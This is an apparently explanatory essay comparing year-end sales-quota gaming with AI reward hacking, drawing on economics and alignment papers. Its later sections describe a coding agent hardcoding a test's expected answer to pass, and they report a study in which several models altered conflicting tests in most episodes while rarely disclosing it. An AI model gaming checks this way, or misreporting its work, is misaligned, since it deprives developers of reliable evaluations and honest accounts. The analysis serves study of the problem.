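| Firm's expected profit before basic salary | $630 | $240 | $648 |

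Under the third plan, hard work in the first month isn't worthwhile because the bonus is still too unlikely. After a first sale, hard work raises the chance of the bonus from 30% to 60%, which is worth exactly $300. Expected sales are therefore 30% higher in the second month than in the first, a small hockey stick, but this plan still earns the firm the most. Paying for each sale would produce 1.2 sales instead of 0.69, but the extra bonuses would cost $1,020 and the extra sales would bring in only $612. If a sale were worth $3,000 to the firm, the third plan would no longer be the best.

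Jerath and Long extend the model to let salespeople bring sales forward or delay them. If the firm writes a new contract for each period, this freedom can even help the firm. It links effort in the second period to the result of the first, so the firm can pay less to motivate effort. In their model, neither a late surge nor a shifted order proves that a pay plan is wasteful.

Their argument applies to firms that have chosen the best available contract, but a real firm may have inherited its plan or copied it from a competitor. The contact-lens maker apparently hadn't found its best plan, since its revenue rose by 9% after it dropped the quota. The argument also covers only effort and the timing of sales. It leaves out discounts of the kind Larkin found and the practice of raising quotas after good results.

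## Is this evidence for Goodhart's law, and does it carry over to AI?

A late surge in sales can be part of a sensible pay plan, so the surge alone cannot show that quotas make sales a worse guide to what a firm wants. Showing that requires a test that covers the firm's interests as well as its sales. AI researchers have developed such a test because they face a similar problem. They train AI systems with a numerical reward that often differs from what they want, a gap they call reward misspecification. Reward hacking means scoring well on a misspecified reward in a way that fails the designers' purpose.

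### A test for proxies

The test comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022). It compares policies, which are rules for what an agent does in each situation. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score but makes the true outcome worse. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. This reward is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. If the owner rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, the robot can't score higher by cleaning fewer rooms.

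The discounted deal in the worked example meets the definition of hacking because it takes the salesperson's total past the quota and leaves the firm $24,900 worse off. But most of that loss is the $20,000 bonus, and an AI developer pays nothing extra for giving a system a higher reward. Apart from the salesperson's pay, the firm loses only the $5,000 discount, and it would lose nothing if the customer signed early at full price. The full-price deal would be hacking only if the firm's true goal includes what it spends on bonuses.

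Extra effort at year-end isn't necessarily hacking. A salesperson who finds a new customer in December and charges full price raises both this year's sales and the firm's profit.

The definition requires only that a harmful switch exist, and almost every proxy allows one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can follow any policy, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Even the proxy for the robot with two rewarded rooms is then hackable, because cleaning the attic half the time scores more than cleaning the kitchen every time but gets half as much done.

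Even without sales data, people could have known that quotas can be gamed. The sales studies matter because they show how often people make harmful switches and how much those switches cost. Larkin, for example, estimated the cost of the software vendor's discounts.

A threshold is hackable even if nobody can change the date of a sale. Skalse and colleagues show this with a proxy that jumps at a threshold while the true reward changes smoothly. Suppose the quota is $1,000,000 and a salesperson can either sell $1,010,000 for certain or pursue a large contract. Pursuing the contract brings total sales of $1,400,000 half the time and $800,000 otherwise, or $1,100,000 on average. With a 2% commission and a $20,000 bonus for meeting the quota, the salesperson earns $40,200 from the certain sales but an average of $32,000 from pursuing the contract.

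### What kind of Goodhart effect is it?

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail. Each could happen in a sales force:

| Variant | How the measure fails | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also selects for luck | A firm promotes everyone who met the quota, including those who were lucky |
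| Extremal | The usual link between score and goal breaks down at extreme scores | A record year comes from one huge order that the customer cannot pay for |
| Causal | The party using the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal | A firm records January's orders in December |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A salesperson offers a discount to reach a quota |

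The discounted deal best fits an adversarial type of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The reward gives the agent a reason to move the measure, in addition to whatever the agent already wanted. The agent then finds another way to move it, by changing something the principal had overlooked or assumed was fixed. In the story this was the number of cobras, and in sales it can be the date of an order.

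Gibbons also distinguishes gaming caused by the shape of a pay plan from gaming caused by the measure itself, and cites Oyer's study as evidence of the first kind. A constant commission rate would remove the reason to move an order between years, but it cannot fix a bad measure. Sears, for example, paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs, and they misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs.

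Gibbons also shows how a firm should respond to a bad measure. Suppose salespeople can spend effort a₁ on finding customers and a₂ on persuading customers to sign early. Only a₁ creates value, but measured sales equal a₁ + a₂. If effort costs ½a₁² + ½a₂² and the firm pays b per unit of measured sales, salespeople choose a₁ = a₂ = b. The total gain, b − b², is greatest at b = ½, where it is ¼. If the measure counted only a₁, the best rate would be 1 and the gain would be ½. The firm with the bad measure should therefore pay half that rate, which produces half that gain.

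So a measure can be closely correlated with the goal and still be a poor thing to reward. Goodhart originally wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure for control, but yearly sales do not collapse as a measure. The year-end rises that Oyer found in three industries were only about 1% to 1.5% of a year's sales. Even if individuals game their sales more than these totals show, a firm can still use yearly sales to distinguish someone who sells $2 million from someone who sells $500,000.

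Sales figures are much less informative near the quota. The difference between $995,000 and $1,005,000 may show little except who was willing to offer a discount. Averaging sales over several years largely removes the effect of shifting order dates, because an order pulled into one year is missing from the next, but it doesn't recover the money lost to discounts.

Oyer's study therefore supports a mild form of Goodhart's law, and only indirectly, because Oyer did not compare firms before and after they introduced quotas. A direct test would check whether sales became a worse predictor of long-run profit after the change.

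### From pay contracts to AI rewards

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compares contracts with AI rewards in detail. Contracts leave gaps because people cannot foresee every situation, working out more terms takes time, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. Designers of AI rewards face similar limits. For instance, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

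Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson for AI as Gibbons does for pay. A strong reward for speed may lead a self-driving car to neglect cooperation with other drivers, which is harder to measure, so a weaker reward for speed may work better.

Oyer's study seems to have had little direct influence on this work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite theories of incentives but not Oyer. An earlier paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), cites Steven Kerr's 1975 article on rewarding one thing while hoping for another, and Gibbons's survey *Incentives in Organizations* (1998). The research database RePEc does not list Oyer among the 1998 survey's references, but the list may be incomplete, because it includes two studies of mutual funds that Gibbons's later survey cites in the same sentence as Oyer. At most, the finding reached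 these AI researchers through a survey.

More recent work still borrows the theory. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's contribution as mostly conceptual and models the principal-agent relationship as an optimization problem. The sales evidence is relevant to such work only if salespeople and AI systems respond to rewards in similar ways.

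### What the two cases share

Suppose developers reward an AI coding agent only if its program passes all 100 tests, and the program passes 99. The agent could raise its reward from 0 to 1 by adding a few lines that recognise the last test's input and return the expected answer. It is in much the same position as the salesperson with $960,000 in sales. An agent whose program passes only 40 tests gains nothing by faking one more, just as the colleague at $700,000 gains no bonus from one more deal.

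If developers instead reward the share of tests passed, faking a test raises either agent's reward by 0.01. This gives the first agent a much smaller incentive to fake a test than it had before, but it gives the second agent an incentive it didn't have. Removing the threshold does not solve the problem, because fake solutions can still pass the tests.

Moving a sale to another year has no obvious counterpart in a single training task, because the task has only one period. Something similar could happen in a long project with several deadlines if an agent met each deadline by leaving known faults for the next stage.

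### How AI systems differ from salespeople

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that economists study people, who have desires of their own. They argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from designers' failure to specify the right reward. The salesperson in the worked example already knows that the discount hurts the firm, so explaining the firm's goals more clearly would not help.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that this difference seems critical but think it matters less once training begins. A system trained on a flawed reward may score well on it in ways that harm its designers, whatever they intended. A company may also use a model that someone else trained, and so have little control over its aims.

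The word "incentive" also means something different for an AI system. A salesperson can look at the running total and calculate what a discount is worth. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* by Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) calls an AI system "incentivized" towards a behaviour only if training makes that behaviour more likely. Such a system need not know that a threshold exists, but it has to try a trick during training, even if only by accident, before the reward can reinforce it. According to *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), an incentive, however it is described, has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

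Another difference is that most people dislike work, whereas designers can in principle build AI agents that have no wish to shirk (Hadfield and Koh, *An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025). Much of the year-end surge at the office-products firm Steenburgh studied came from effort, which salespeople may put off because it is unpleasant, so that evidence is of little use to AI developers. Larkin's evidence on discounts is more relevant because it concerns agents raising a score at the principal's expense.

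Firms also know most of what their salespeople can do, and can limit discounts or fix prices, as the contact-lens maker did. Custom and law rule out much of what the firm's own rules don't cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine hiring someone to carry boxes under a contract that does not mention vases. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, knowing that they would be blamed or have to pay for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Sales studies therefore measure gaming by people who mostly stay within accepted limits, and may understate what an agent without those limits would do.

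#### Does economic theory offer reassurance?

The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He is responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that AI systems pursuing easily measured goals will gradually leave people unable to influence society's course. Economists have found that many factors, such as hidden information and noisy results, make delegation harder, but Hanson says they have not found that smarter agents do, all else equal. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. Hanson thinks those who expect AI to be radically different have the burden of arguing for it. Larkin's estimate is consistent with his view, since gaming was expensive for the software vendor but did not ruin it.

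However, in most of these models the principal knows every action available to the agent, so even a perfectly rational agent cannot surprise the principal. Such models cannot show how much damage a surprise would do. Economists have also rarely modelled a principal who reasons less well than the agent. Finally, small changes in assumptions can reverse a result. In the theory of quotas, for example, the best plan depends on how luck is distributed.

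Other models allow much larger losses. Skalse and colleagues cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that, under certain assumptions, optimizing a proxy that leaves out some of what people value can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad. Neither this result nor the models Hanson relies on can show how large the losses from real AI systems will be, because each depends on its own assumptions about what the agent can do.

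Hadfield and Koh warn economists against simply relabelling the people in their models as AI agents. Language models sometimes choose as a textbook economic agent would, but other research questions whether their preferences are stable. Small differences from human behaviour can also grow when many agents interact. Designers also can't assume that a system pursues the goal they trained it for. In one experiment, a language model trained to write insecure code also began recommending an assassin to a user with marital troubles, which the theory of sales quotas would not predict.

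### A recent economic model of reward hacking

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* by Wang and Huang (2026) applies the economics of multiple tasks to AI, also without citing Oyer. An agent divides a limited budget of effort, such as computation, among several qualities of its work. Its evaluators measure only some of them. The agent behaves as if quality i had this weight:

- **If evaluators measure it:** λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
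- **If they do not:** (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the quality's true importance, rᵢ is its weight in the reward, and λ is the extent to which the reward, rather than the designers' real goal, drives behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above zero and evaluation is incomplete, the agent chooses a worse mix of effort than the designers would.

For example, suppose two qualities are equally important, evaluators measure only one, and λ is 0.5. If w and r are both 1, the agent gives the measured quality a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured one. The result is worth about 5% less than if the agent had split its effort evenly.

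Wang and Huang also argue that hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain tools, because developers cannot test every combination. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check, and 20 create at least 210. But lower coverage does not always mean a larger loss. With 210 equally important qualities, one of them measured, and the same weights as before, the loss in the example falls to about 0.2%, because the agent still spreads nearly all of its effort across the other 209. If the reward's weight on the measured quality instead rises from 1 to 210, the loss is about 86%. The conclusion therefore depends on how the reward changes as tools are added, which their proof does not cover.

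Developers can get more from the theoretical model than firms can, because they can often inspect an AI system's reward model and estimate in advance which qualities the agent will neglect. However, the theoretical model has a single period and no thresholds, so it describes gaming caused by the measure but not the kind that quotas produce.

### What does the sales evidence add to direct measurements?

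Researchers can also measure cheating by AI agents directly. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents 20 small tasks, following the approach of ImpossibleBench, a 2025 test by Zhong and colleagues. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted it. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told them that a task would be accepted when all tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. These three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time, but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority, there was no cheating in 280 episodes across seven models.

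A similar sentence would probably do less to stop a salesperson, who would still want the $20,000 bonus. On these tasks, at least, much of the cheating may have come from unclear priorities. The sales evidence cannot predict how often AI agents cheat, but it suggests a further experiment. Developers could train two otherwise identical agents, rewarding one only when all tests pass and the other for each test passed. If thresholds affect AI agents as they affect salespeople, the first agent should cheat mostly when it is one or two tests short, while the second should cheat about equally often at any score.
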